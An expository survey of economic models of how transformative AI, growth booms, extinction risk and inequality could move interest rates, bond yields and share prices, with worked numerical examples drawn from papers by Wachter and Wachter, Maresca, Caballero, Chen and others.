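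Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, applied the disaster model to sudden gains instead of sudden losses. They estimated that the AI sector's productivity would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the data centres that the largest technology companies are building. They then assumed that further jumps of this size have a 50% chance in each of two years and about 4% a year after that, a figure they derived from share prices. Long-run growth comes to about 7% a year on average. Yet with risk aversion of 3 and an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1, the riskless rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Under the Ramsey rule with γ at 1, five extra percentage points of growth would raise the rate by five points.

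A rough version of their case shows that much of the reason the effect is small is the choice of preferences. Suppose everyone's consumption has a 4% chance each year of jumping to 2.7 times its level. Under power utility with γ at 3, the jump term adds 3.8 percentage points to the interest rate, close to its limit of 4. Under recursive preferences with the same risk aversion and an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 1, it adds about 0.35 points, close to their figure. People with these recursive preferences are disappointed by a year without a boom, because it leaves them poorer than they had hoped, so they place a higher value on a bond that pays in that year.

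The standard lognormal formula gets the sign of the interest rate change wrong here. Yearly log growth in this example has a mean of 4.0% and a variance of 0.038. With γ at 3, the formula gives a growth effect of 11.9 points and a precautionary saving effect of 17.1 points, implying that the interest rate falls by about 5 points. Under power utility, the rate actually rises by 3.8 points, because consumption never falls in this economy. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance includes many years in which consumption falls, and those years drive the precautionary term.

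### When the sums do not add up

Some growth models reach infinite output at a finite date, called a singularity. Bonds maturing after that date have no yield only if everyone knows the date. If a singularity instead has a chance p of happening before a bond matures in T years, the bond is worth nothing in those futures and its usual amount in the rest, so its yield rises by −ln(1 − p)/T. A 20% chance within thirty years adds 0.74 percentage points to the yield of a thirty-year bond. Even a forecaster who regards infinite output as shorthand for "extremely rich" can price bonds this way. Forecasters still have to estimate p, and according to the literature review in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), automating AI research would produce explosive growth only under demanding conditions.

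Assets that pay forever are harder to price because their price is the sum of infinitely many terms. If payments grow at g and the interest rate is r, the sum is finite only when r is greater than g. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and steady growth of 30%, r is 31%, and a share in the whole economy's consumption costs 100 times its yearly payment. At γ = 0.5, the bottom of the range that Chow and colleagues regard as usual, r is 16% and the price is infinite. Similarly, in Barro's model, people's expected utility is finite only if the expected return on shares exceeds expected growth.

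This limit applies to the booms in Wachter and Wachter's model. A company that requires a 15% return has a finite value only if the permanent chance of a boom is below about 9% a year. They can use 50% because that chance lasts for only two years, and they acknowledge that a longer period could make values infinite.

In a harsher example from Chen, output rises tenfold and the investor's consumption falls by half. The model's AI shares then have no finite price, which Chen interprets to mean that insurance against the break is infinitely valuable. The cause is at least partly technical, because the break can happen repeatedly in the model, each time with the same probability and the same proportional damage. If it could happen only once, the discounted dividends after it would have a finite sum, and the price would be finite.

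An infinite price usually means that the forecaster has assumed fast growth for too long. Growth of 30% a year for a century would multiply output by about 250 billion, which even forecasters who assume 30% growth don't believe will happen. Forecasters can avoid this by ending the fast growth at some date, after which the economy returns to a rate it can sustain indefinitely. The risk of an infinite price is also a reason to forecast bond yields before share prices, since pricing a bond with a fixed maturity involves no infinite sum.

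### Will anyone honour the bond?

All these prices assume that the bond pays what was promised, but Barro judges that 25 of his 60 disasters (42%) involved partial default on government bills. Rich countries rarely refused outright to pay, though the Bolsheviks repudiated Russia's bonds in 1918 and the United States refused in its constitution to honour Confederate bonds. Governments more often defaulted through inflation. After inflation, bills earned about 7.5% a year during the Great Depression in the countries with data, while shares lost about 15%. In the Second World War bills lost about 18% a year, more than shares did.

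Inflation-linked bonds protect against that kind of loss only as long as governments honor the link to inflation. American bonds once carried gold clauses, which promised payment in gold value to protect lenders if the dollar lost value. The government cancelled them in the 1930s, when the price of gold rose and they would have paid out. Barro counts this as a partial default. Belgium and the Netherlands never formally defaulted after the Second World War, but they forced bondholders to accept assets that were hard to sell. West Germany exchanged its old currency for a new one at ten to one in 1948.

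How much this matters for yields depends on whether the break is a boom or a fall in consumption. After a boom, bonds are worth so little to their owners that losing them hardly changes today's price. In the worked case with h at 3%, the thirty-year yield would be 6% instead of 5.6% if the arrival of AI cancelled every government bond. After a fall in consumption, the payment is worth much more to bondholders, so losing it has a larger effect on yields. With a 1% yearly chance of a 25% fall and γ at 4, a bond that pays in full yields 2.2 points less than it would without the risk. If the government withholds a quarter of the payment after the fall, the bond yields only 1.4 points less. If it withholds 68%, the yield is the same as without the risk, and if it pays nothing, the yield is a point higher.

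A high yield on government bonds could mean that investors expect to be much richer, that they fear extinction, or that they fear the government will default. Estimating the risk of default requires a judgement about politics, which no growth model includes. Even a government willing to pay might struggle to work out what it owed on inflation-linked bonds, because the price index would have to compare what people bought before the break with what they bought after it.

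### What regime-switching models can rescue

A regime-switching model divides time into periods with different rules, such as calm and turbulent markets, and assigns a probability to moving from one to another. The formula for an uncertain arrival date is a simple case with two regimes, one with 2% growth and one with 30%, in which the economy never switches back. The Ramsey rule works as usual within each regime, so a forecaster can keep using it and give the break its own probability.

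Once the model includes a third regime for a bad outcome, the choice of γ, which made almost no difference before, can determine whether yields rise or fall. Suppose again that h is 3%, but that one arrival in ten halves the consumption of the people who price bonds, after which it grows at 2% as before. The other nine start 30% growth. With γ at 1, the thirty-year yield rises by 1.9 points instead of 2.6. With γ at 2 it rises by 1.4, and with γ at 4 it falls by 1.0. Forecasters would do better to spend their time on the bad regime than on whether the good one has growth of 20% or 40%.

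Statistical versions of these models estimate their regimes from past data. *Multi-regime Markov-switching models with time-varying transition probabilities* (2026) fits one to US Treasury yields and finds that high interest rates make a switch to the most volatile regime more likely. A forecaster could use this to describe how bonds behave in ordinary turbulence, but not to estimate a regime of 30% annual growth or the chance of entering it, because no government bond has ever traded in an economy growing that fast.

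Research on climate policy is closer to what a forecaster of AI needs because it also studies a future break. *Market-implied time to transition to a low-carbon economy* (2026) uses twin bonds, pairs that differ mainly in that one bond funds environmental projects. The price difference within a pair, known as the greenium, should shrink or disappear once the economy has moved away from fossil fuels. The model defines the regime by the date by which investors expect this to happen, and infers that date from the differences between pairs with different maturities. The method needs an event with a rough deadline and two bonds that the event affects differently. Transformative AI has no government-set date like those for cutting emissions, and nobody sells a pair of otherwise identical bonds of which only one depends on whether it arrives.

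## Deciding whose consumption sets the interest rate

A boom can make the economy much richer while leaving some people poorer, and the Ramsey rule then gives a different interest rate for each group. Suppose that people who own AI capital expect their consumption to grow by 15% a year, while workers expect theirs to fall by 1% a year. With ρ at 1% and γ at 2, the owners would lend only at 31% or more, while the workers would lend at any rate above −1%.

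If the owners account for a fifth of consumption, total consumption grows by 2.2% at first, and the rule gives an interest rate of 5.4%. This is correct if the two groups can trade freely. The workers then lend to the owners, who spend part of their future wealth early, until both groups' consumption grows at 2.2% and the rule gives 5.4% for each. Treating the whole economy as one representative consumer assumes this kind of trade.

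Owners may not be able to borrow on that scale, though, because lenders would have to trust them to repay out of profits that do not exist yet. If nobody can borrow at all, the workers have no one to lend to. They bid up the price of any bond until they are content to hold none, which happens at −1%. The owners would gladly borrow at that rate but cannot. In such an economy the Euler equation becomes an inequality,

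u′(c₀) ≥ β (1 + r) E[u′(c₁)],

and holds exactly only for the group keenest to save. The riskless rate is the lowest of the rates that the different groups would demand.

The −1% rate also depends on there being no bonds to buy. For the rate to be 3%, workers' consumption would have to grow by 1% a year while their wages shrank by 1% a year. Over thirty years, a worker could manage this by saving about 23% of their pay at the start, building up bonds worth roughly two years of starting pay, and spending them all by the end. If governments and companies issue that many bonds, 3% is possible, so −1% is a floor. Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues (2025) find in *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand* that the supply of US assets fell for a time after 1950 and then rose sharply, and that government debt was one of the main causes. A forecaster who expects the rise to continue has a reason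 to forecast a rate well above −1%.

### When inequality leaves the rule intact

The Ramsey rule can still hold when consumption is unequal. *Incomplete Markets and Aggregate Demand* (Werning, 2016) starts from the same extreme case, in which nobody can borrow and there are no outside assets. It shows that if household income risk is acyclical, meaning it does not rise or fall with the economy, the interest rate depends on total consumption as it would with one representative consumer.

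A simple version shows why. Write a household's consumption as its share s of total consumption C. Under power utility, the ratio of its marginal utilities splits into two factors, (C₁/C₀)^(−γ) and (s₁/s₀)^(−γ). If total consumption grows at a known rate g, the Euler equation for the keenest saver becomes

r = ρ + γg − x,

where x is the logarithm of E[(s₁/s₀)^(−γ)]. The value of x is large for people who might lose a big part of their share.

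If every household has a 5% chance each year of losing 30% of its share, and otherwise gains a little, then x is about 2.2 percentage points when γ is 2. The riskless rate is then about 2.8% at 2% growth and 8.8% at 5% growth, compared with 5% and 11% without uninsured risk. Because this risk lowers the rate by the same amount in both cases, raising growth from 2% to 5% still raises the rate by six points.

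This matters for the choice of k, which is how much the interest rate rises for each extra point of growth. Real yields near 3% fit γ = 1 if people can insure against every risk. They fit γ = 2, which implies k = 2, nearly as well if people face uninsured risk of this size. So today's yields are weaker evidence for k = 1 than they appear.

The benchmark fails if the news that raises growth also makes people more likely to lose part of their share, and AI could well do both. Suppose growth rises from 2% to 5% while the yearly chance of losing 30% of one's share rises from 5% to 20%. Then x rises to 9.6 percentage points, and the riskless rate falls from 2.8% to 1.4% even though growth is higher. If the chance rises only to about 17%, the higher risk offsets the faster growth and the rate stays at 2.8%.

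### A race to own capital

People who fear for their wages want to save more, but the effect on bond yields depends on what they can buy. In Maresca's 2025 model, everyone can buy capital. When transformative AI arrives, it takes over all human work at once. Total labour stays the same, but households now own it in proportion to (k/K)^λ, where k is a household's capital, K is the average household's capital and λ sets how strongly a household's share depends on its wealth. At λ = 0 every household gets an equal share, as if the government had given each one an AI worker that earned its old wage. At λ = 1 a household with 10% more capital than the others gets 10% more AI labour, and at λ = 4 it gets 46% more.

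Capital therefore gives its owner both the ordinary return from machines and a chance at a bigger share of AI wages. That chance adds roughly p·λ·V/k per unit of capital, where p is the probability that AI arrives next year and V is the value of all the AI wages the household would then receive. Productivity grows by 30% a year after AI arrives, and wages eventually grow with it. Since γ is 1, marginal utility falls about as fast as wages rise, so V is very large, with wages in the fiftieth year counting for more than half as much as those in the first. V is worth roughly 99 years of wages with the model's time preference of about 1%, but only about 24 with 4%. Time preference matters a great deal here, though it barely affects the Ramsey rule.

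Bonds carry no such bonus, so households hold them only if higher interest makes up for its absence. This raises the bond rate above the return on capital. The table gives real interest rates in the model's first year. Maresca fitted the arrival dates to forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and by users of the forecasting site Metaculus. The Metaculus users give higher odds of an early arrival than Cotra does.

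| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no race) | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Without the race, only long rates rise much, as in the example with an uncertain arrival date. With it, the one-year rate at least triples, and nearly all of that increase comes from letting wealth count at all. Raising λ from 2 to 4 adds less than a percentage point.

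Households in this model save about 80% of output at first, whereas without the race they would run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years. The high saving lowers the return to capital while the bond rate stays high. The model predicts this gap, so a difference between the two rates doesn't mean that either is wrong. Nobody gains from the race, because all households save equally and end up with equal shares, and Maresca compares it to a prisoner's dilemma. He calls the saving rates extreme and expects that borrowing limits, gradual automation or differing beliefs would moderate them. He also doubts that the average household shares the beliefs of people who follow AI closely.

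The size of the prize depends on two debatable assumptions, that all capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour and that bonds do not. If bonds counted too, a lender would get the same bonus as the owner of a machine, the bond rate would fall back to the return on capital, and the race would push rates down. Excluding bonds makes sense if a stake in AI means owning AI companies or chips, but then the model should also exclude other capital, such as houses and bakeries.

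The other assumption is that the supply of AI labour is fixed, so one household's gain is another's loss. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes an economy in which growth comes from adding computing power, and wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. In that economy, someone who wasn't rich when AI arrived could still buy computers afterwards, so wealth at the time of arrival would matter much less.

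### Savers who can only buy bonds

Maresca's 2026 paper reaches the opposite result. According to the abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution, the riskless rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11% and the equity premium rises from 6% to over 20%. Bond yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if AI adoption is very fast. In a representative-consumer model with ρ at 1% and γ at 2, 11% growth would imply a riskless rate of 23%.

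The two models predict opposite effects on interest rates because they differ on who can buy capital. Blockworks quotes the paper as saying that people who live on their wages and cannot invest in risky assets save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". In both models, people save because they fear AI will take their wages. In the 2025 model they can buy the capital that will replace them, so bonds must pay more to compete. In the 2026 model workers can buy only safe assets, so they bid up the price of bonds and the rate falls. Growth still raises the return on capital, but only shareholders receive it.

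A gap of 20 percentage points between the returns on shares and bonds gives workers a strong reason to get around the barrier. Over twenty years, $10,000 would stay at $10,000 with zero interest but grow to about $380,000 at 20% a year. Shares are risky, and some people would avoid them anyway, but each worker who moves even part of their savings into shares weakens the effect. Chen's model, in which a break halves the typical investor's share of consumption, depends on the same barrier. If households could trade the private AI capital, they would be insured against the break, and AI shares would lose most of the extra value investors give them as a hedge.

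Where no such barrier exists, inequality no longer affects the results, and they are much milder. Wachter and Wachter, who use a single set of preferences for the whole economy, find that the equity premium rises by about three points and the riskless rate rises only slightly. According to Blockworks, Maresca says that his two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". A range from zero to 16% is too wide to be a forecast, so a forecaster has to decide how many bond buyers can also buy a stake in AI.

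### When the winners save more

The people who gain from AI can also cause a savings glut, in which savers want to save more than borrowers will take at the going interest rate. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models workers who own nothing and spend their wages, and capitalists who enjoy being wealthy as well as consuming. A capitalist's utility in a year is log c + θW, where c is consumption, W is wealth and θ is how strongly they value wealth. As capitalists get richer and consume more, an extra dollar of consumption adds less utility but an extra dollar of wealth adds the same amount, so they become keener to save.

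When their wealth is constant, capitalists consume exactly what it earns, c = RW, where R is the return. Their Euler equation requires R = ρ − θc. Combining the two gives

R = ρ/(1 + θW).

With ρ at 4% and θW at one third, the rate is 3%. If AI triples W, the rate falls to 2%. AI raises W by doing work that people used to do, which shifts the income from that work to the AI's owners. Wages in this model never fall below their starting level and end up higher, but workers' share of income shrinks. The saving that lowers the rate therefore comes from owners who are content, rather than from fearful workers as in Maresca's 2026 paper.

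In Caballero's model, excessive optimism about AI raises the interest rate and can later leave it lower than before. The economy can settle at a low or a high stock of capital, and investors with correct beliefs never move it from one to the other. Overly optimistic investors can, because they expect an extra return x that AI capital does not really pay, bid up its price and build more of it. During the boom the interest rate equals the actual return plus x, so it is high while capital earns little. If investors have built enough by the time they lose faith, the capital stays and the rate settles below where it began. If they lose faith too soon, valuations crash and the economy drifts back to its starting point. Caballero's figures are illustrative, so they are not estimates of how large either movement would be.

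The long-run fall in the rate also applies to an economy that has stopped growing. While consumption grows, the rate is ρ − θc plus the growth rate. With ρ at 4%, θc at 1% and growth at 30%, the rate starts at 33%, so explosive growth at first outweighs the glut. But θc grows along with consumption, and after about twelve years the formula would give a negative rate. The formula works for comparing two levels of wealth, but not for forecasting decades of explosive growth.

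### Which assumptions fit the evidence

Evidence from the past half-century supports the idea that a stronger desire to save can lower real interest rates for decades. Rachel (2025), in *A Capital Market Equilibrium Perspective on the Natural Rate of Interest*, attributes the long fall in the neutral rate to shifts in the supply and demand for capital, especially supply. Auclert and colleagues list rising inequality, ageing, foreign buyers and slower productivity growth among the causes of a surge in demand for US assets. Saving by the rich can lower rates even if they don't buy bonds themselves. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, Ludwig Straub and his colleagues found that the rich put much of their saving into company shares. The companies hold some of their cash in government bonds, which lowers borrowing costs.

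Kim and Mehra's model is the closest historical parallel to Maresca's 2026 paper. It explains part of the riskless rate by the fact that a shrinking group of people owns the shares. As inequality grows, shareholders' consumption becomes more volatile and workers' wages less stable, so both groups want more safe assets and real rates fall.

Rising inequality may have lowered the neutral rate by one percentage point over the past thirty years. Economists expect rapid AI to concentrate wealth further and to add one point to growth. If that concentration lowered the rate by another point, it would offset the effect of the extra growth when k is 1, but it would offset only a small part of the effect of 30% growth.

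Expectations about wages are harder to establish. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) quote Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, who argues that AI could raise the neutral rate partly because households will expect higher wages and save less. Maresca assumes the opposite about workers. Restrepo's result falls in between, because labour's share of income goes to zero as everything else grows, so wages need not fall. Workers who expected flat consumption would lend at ρ, or 1% in the opening example.

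Spending in 2026 fits neither of Maresca's models well. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that investment in data centres is pushing rates up, though weaker housing investment offsets this for now. He also reports that people are consuming more because they are wealthier. Households racing to own AI capital would be consuming less, as would Caballero's capitalists, who fund the boom that way. Frightened workers would be pulling real yields down, yet those yields rose during 2026, though large deficits could be hiding the workers' effect. Caballero's account of the boom matches the heavy investment and rising rates, but so would any investment boom, including one with no lasting fall in rates afterwards.

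Whether a household gains or loses depends on how much of its income comes from capital. Suppose AI halves wages and triples income from capital. A household that gets 10% of its income from capital becomes 25% poorer, one that gets 30% becomes 25% richer, and one that gets 20% breaks even. If capital's share of total income was 35% before AI, the economy becomes 37.5% richer, but we can't tell from that average which households can afford to stop saving.

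Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, tries to work out which side of such a line the United States is on. In the model, households cannot insure against risks to their skills and own only part of the profits from automation. Their return on savings is therefore the return on machines plus their share of those profits per unit of capital. For example, if machines earn 5%, profits equal 4% of the capital stock, and households own half of the profits, then savers earn 7% and outsiders receive the other half of the profits.

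Bayraktar compares a scenario in which automation leaves consumption and capital lower than they would otherwise be with one in which it raises both. US data on AI adoption, investment, wages, share ownership and spending habits put the country near the boundary between them. The bad scenario is a stress test with severe parameters. Automation cuts paid low-skilled work by about 80% and raises yearly depreciation from 6% to about 18% by making old equipment obsolete. The model also compares only steady states, so it cannot give a path for interest rates. Its most useful finding for a forecaster is that the outcome depends heavily on ownership and retraining, and the data on both are still inconclusive.

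Bond yields depend on the consumption of households that hold bonds, directly or through a pension fund, and most people with enough savings to do that probably own some shares too. That makes Maresca's strict barrier hard to believe for the typical bondholder, though some would still lose more in wages than they gained on their shares. A forecaster can allow for this by using bondholders' expected consumption growth as g. Suppose AI raises total growth from 2% to 5%, k is 1 and the current real yield is 3%. If bondholders' consumption grows at the same 5% a year, the yield rises to 6%. If it grows by only 3%, the yield rises to 4%, and if it falls by 1% a year, the yield drops to zero.

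## Forecasting returns on shares and other risky assets

Faster growth can change the price of an inflation-linked bond only by changing the interest rate, because the bond pays a fixed real amount. Share dividends usually grow with the economy, so faster growth pushes share prices up by increasing dividends and down by raising the rate at which investors discount them. Which effect is larger depends on how people value future consumption, and under economists' usual assumptions about this, share prices could either rise or fall.

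### Dividends against discount rates

Imagine a share in the whole economy, whose dividends are a fixed fraction of total consumption and so grow at the same rate, g. If the dividend is D today, the dividend in t years is D·e^(gt), which is worth D·e^(gt)·e^(−rt) now. Adding up all future dividends gives a price of D/(r − g), provided that r is greater than g. Under the Ramsey rule r = ρ + γg, so the price-dividend ratio, the price as a multiple of the yearly dividend, is

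P/D = 1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g).

The table uses a ρ of 2% and assumes that each growth rate lasts forever.

| γ | Ratio at 2% growth | Ratio at 10% growth | Expected return at 2% growth | Expected return at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 8.3 | 6% | 22% |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 4% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 100 | no finite value | 3% | none |

If dividend growth rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year, the discount rate rises by sixteen points when γ is 2, and the price falls by two thirds. When γ is 1, the discount rate rises by the same eight points as growth, so the price doesn't change. When γ is 0.5, the discount rate rises by only four points, to 7%. This is below the growth rate, so the present value of dividends is infinite. If growth instead returns to 2% after twenty years, the price-dividend ratio rises from 100 to about 210 when γ is 0.5, and falls from 25 to about 10 when γ is 2.

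Under recursive preferences, 1/ψ replaces γ, so faster growth raises share prices only if ψ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, is above 1. With Havranek's upper limit of 0.8, the ratio in the same example falls from 40 to 22, while with the 1.5 that asset-pricing researchers favour, the price is infinite. Chow and colleagues give this dependence on the elasticity as one reason for preferring bonds, although in one sentence they mistakenly write that growth lowers prices when the elasticity is above 1. In their example, which uses an elasticity of 0.1 estimated from mortgage choices, prices fall strongly, as the formula requires.

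A forecaster could be right about growth and still get the direction of the stock market wrong, because the direction depends on k, the rise in the interest rate for each extra point of growth. According to Wachter and Wachter, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had a dividend yield (yearly dividends divided by price) of 1.06% in May 2026. Suppose investors come to expect one extra point of growth forever. If k is 3, the dividend yield has to rise to 3.06%, and prices fall by 65%. If k is 0.5, the yield drops to 0.56% and prices nearly double. If k is 1, the central value, prices don't change.

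### The day of the news and the years afterwards

A share's expected return in these examples is its dividend yield plus dividend growth. With γ at 2, that is 4% plus 2% before the news of faster growth, and 12% plus 10% after it. Existing shareholders lose two thirds of their money on the day of the news, while anyone who buys the next morning earns 22% a year. An existing shareholder who reinvests all the dividends breaks even after about five years, and after about seven has as much as if growth had stayed at 2%. A forecast of high returns on shares can therefore be correct over a decade even if shareholders lose most of their money in the first week.

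A sudden rise in the level of dividends would reduce the fall in price. If dividends tripled overnight as growth went to 10%, the price would not change, because 8.3 times the new dividend is 25 times the old one.

When the date is uncertain, the loss comes in two stages. If γ is still 2 and the jump to 10% growth has a 3% chance of arriving each year, the ratio falls from 25 to 17.9 when investors learn of that chance. It falls to 8.3 when the boom arrives, a further loss of 53%. Shareholders earn 7.6% in years when nothing happens, but their expected return is 6% once the chance of that loss is included. Past returns from a period without such a break would therefore overstate the average return on shares. In other models they would understate it, because shareholders do well when the break comes.

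### Which companies get the profits

Listed companies may not keep a fixed share of consumption. Chow and colleagues point out that an unlisted company might develop transformative AI, or that a government might nationalise the company that does. They also mention AI companies' promises to limit or give away extreme profits, such as the profit cap OpenAI had when they wrote in 2023.

Extinction would make every share worthless. A yearly extinction risk d adds to ρ in the price formula, so with γ at 1, a permanent risk of 0.35% a year would cut the ratio from 50 to about 43. Bond yields rise whether investors expect faster growth or extinction, so share prices could in principle help tell the two apart. That works only if expecting faster growth raises share prices, which requires k to be below 1 or listed companies to gain a larger share of income.

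New companies can also take income from old ones. Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas call this displacement risk (*Displacement risk and asset returns*, 2012). In their model, innovation cuts the profits of existing firms and makes older workers' skills less valuable. People cannot insure against this, because the entrepreneurs and workers who will benefit have not yet entered the economy and cannot sell a claim on their future income. Kogan gives an example in the HuffPost article *Innovation Poses Risks for Older Workers and Firms*. Average household consumption starts at $100,000. Ten years later, four fifths of households are the original ones, consuming $120,000 each, and the rest are newcomers consuming $200,000 each. The average has risen by 36%, but the original households' consumption has risen by only 20%.

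Today's shareholders are among the original households, so the Ramsey rule should use their 20% consumption growth. With ρ at 2% and γ at 2, they would require a return of about 5.6% a year, compared with 8.1% if the rule used the economy-wide average. Using total growth to forecast dividends is a similar mistake, because part of the extra profit will go to companies whose shares nobody can buy yet.

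Growth companies, whose value lies mostly in future projects, lose less from displacement on average than value companies, whose shares are cheap relative to their present business. Growth shares therefore hold up better when innovation hurts their owners in other ways, so investors accept a lower average return on them. Gârleanu and colleagues use this to explain why value shares have historically earned more, and argue that displacement also helps explain the high equity premium.

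### Why AI shares could crash even if AI succeeds

Shares in innovative companies have often soared and then collapsed, as in the 1920s and the late 1990s. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) shows how this can happen even if everyone is rational. In its model, a few small firms try out a new technology while investors watch to see how productive it is. If it looks productive enough, the whole economy pays to convert to it.

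The important change is that the risk spreads from one company to the whole economy. Suppose a company will make a single payment in twenty years, and the payment is equally likely to stay at $1 or to grow by 10% a year, compounded continuously, to $7.39. The average is $4.19. While the technology affects only this company, investors can spread the risk across many others, so they value the payment at its average. Now suppose the whole economy will adopt the technology, so that everyone's wealth grows or stands still along with the company. The large payment then arrives only when everyone is already rich and values an extra dollar less. With γ at 2, the payment is worth about as much as a certain $1.12, a fall of more than 70% even though its expected size hasn't changed.

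During a successful revolution, good news about the technology raises expected profits but also adds risk, because it makes adoption more likely. The profits matter more at first and the risk matters more later, so prices rise and then fall. Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories, of which about 2% ended in adoption. On average in those histories, the new firms' market value fell from its peak by 2.9 times the book value of their capital, over about five years. In one revolution in twenty, the fall took less than 1.7 years. Investors in the model never expect a crash. The average shows one only because it excludes the roughly 98% of histories in which the technology wasn't adopted.

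As evidence, Pástor and Veronesi compare the internet with the early American railways. Between 1997 and 2002, the volatility of the technology-heavy NASDAQ index tripled, and its tendency to move with the wider market doubled. Share prices on the NASDAQ and the older exchanges reached their lows in 2002, and US productivity growth then accelerated. Railway shares fell further than others before and during 1857, about when large-scale adoption became certain. Two episodes are a small sample, and Pástor and Veronesi use the model itself to date the end of the internet revolution to 2002, so the match with that year's low in prices is weaker evidence than it looks. Share prices would also have followed a similar path if investors had simply been too optimistic.

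The model also holds the riskless yield at zero, so it leaves out the rise in interest rates that faster growth would bring. In an AI boom, the fall is likely to be deeper if k is well above 1. In a version where the gains eventually pass to workers and customers, the rise and fall are smaller for the same parameters.

In Caballero's alternative explanation of a crash, high valuations fund AI investment, and a loss of confidence can reverse the whole boom. A fall in AI shares could therefore mean that the boom is failing, as in his account, or that the technology is about to spread through the economy, as in Pástor and Veronesi's. Share prices alone would not distinguish the two, though continued investment would favour the second. Wachter and Wachter note that American railway mileage grew from 9,000 in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, so the slump of 1857 came near the start of the expansion.

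### Buying AI shares as insurance

Chen uses displacement risk to explain why AI shares might already be expensive. In his baseline, γ is 4, people discount next year by 4%, and growth is 2% in normal years. An AI break multiplies total consumption by 1.5 but leaves the typical investor 25% poorer. AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the break and 32% after it, so their dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while other companies' dividends rise by 20%.

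With relative risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to someone whose consumption has just fallen by 25%, because 0.75^(−4) ≈ 3.2. AI shares pay most when investors need money most, so investors bid up their price in advance, which raises their price-dividend ratios.

| Yearly chance of a break | Chance that a break means extinction | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares relative to others |
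|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

The risk of extinction weakens the effect because insurance is worthless if nobody survives to collect. Only breaks that people survive add to the price of AI shares, and a 20% chance that a break causes extinction lowers the probability of a survivable one by a fifth.

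The extra value depends almost entirely on investors ending up poorer. If a break raised their consumption by 50% along with everyone else's, the price-dividend ratios in the 1% case would be about 9.1 for AI shares and 8.8 for others. Expected redistribution would also reduce the extra value. Under Chen's tax formula, if the investor starts with 70% of consumption and a tenth of the money is lost to waste, a 20% tax on AI owners would be enough to prevent the investor from losing anything in a break. AI shares would then cost only about 1.2 times as much as others, relative to dividends. Forecasts of AI share prices therefore depend partly on forecasts of tax policy.

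The model's predictions about returns are much less convincing. At a 1% chance of a break without extinction, it implies an average return of 7.3% on AI shares, 9.9% on other shares and 10.4% on a riskless bond. Shares earn less than the bond in the model because both kinds of shares pay more after a break. Historically, shares have earned several percentage points more than safe debt, and real yields are near 3%. Chen's evidence that AI shares are expensive is also weak. The NASDAQ has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but part of that reflects higher earnings, and both indexes contain AI companies.

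AI agents wrote the main text. Chen corrected a handful of errors by hand, and he warns readers in the preface about remaining mistakes. One of the three propositions, about investors blocking AI development that would benefit society, is wrong as stated because it includes extinction risk. Chen blames his own instructions for this error, which the agents assigned to find errors missed. The agents did catch invented data in the opening chart of earlier versions.

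Solving the pricing equation one break at a time confirms the main price results in the table, 26.5 and 13.3. But the paper's simple formula for AI shares gives about 76 instead of 26.5, because it assumes that the ratio stays the same after a break, as if AI companies could keep more than doubling their share of all dividends. The paper calls the formula an approximation but doesn't mention that its result here is almost three times the correct value.

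### Growth expectations in AI capital spending

Companies' spending offers a way to estimate what managers expect of AI without using share prices. Wachter and Wachter start with Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which together invested $155 billion in 2022. By mid-2026, forecasts put the total at $755 billion for that year and $1,090 billion for 2027. The calculation goes as follows:

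1. AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. If the $155 billion of 2022 only replaced what wore out, the companies had $620 billion of capital.
2. In the model, a company's best capital stock is proportional to its productivity. If productivity rises by a factor x, the company wants x times as much capital.
3. Reaching that level in the first year and replacing depreciation in all four years from 2024 to 2027 costs 620 × (1.75x − 0.75) billion dollars.
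4. Actual and forecast spending for those years comes to $2,452 billion, so x is about 2.7.

This gives the productivity gain that would make the spending just break even. It reflects managers' beliefs, which may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter raise the possibility of a bubble, or of a race in which each company invests as if it will win. They repeated the calculation for each company, as if each were building only for itself, and got factors from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Some of the 2022 money went to warehouses and offices, so the true starting stock of AI capital was smaller and the implied gain is larger.

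One gain of this size in an AI sector that began at about 3% of output adds about 5% to US output by 2030. Wachter and Wachter assume even odds of another such gain in 2029 and again in 2030. This gives a 50% chance of one extra gain, which would bring the total increase to 20%, and a 25% chance of two, which would bring it to 58%. They chose even odds to represent the greatest uncertainty, and the spending data do not support one scenario over another.

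For later years, the forecast uses share prices. Adding an assumed premium of 5% to a real yield of 2.7% gives a required return of about 8%. Subtracting the 1.06% dividend yield leaves dividend growth of about 7% a year, from which the forecast derives its 4% yearly chance of further gains. With a premium of 3%, the same method gives growth of 4.6% and a chance of 2.7%. Companies also buy back their own shares, which raises dividends per share without raising total profits. If buybacks shrink the number of shares by 2% a year, the growth estimate falls from 7% to 5% and the chance to about 3%.

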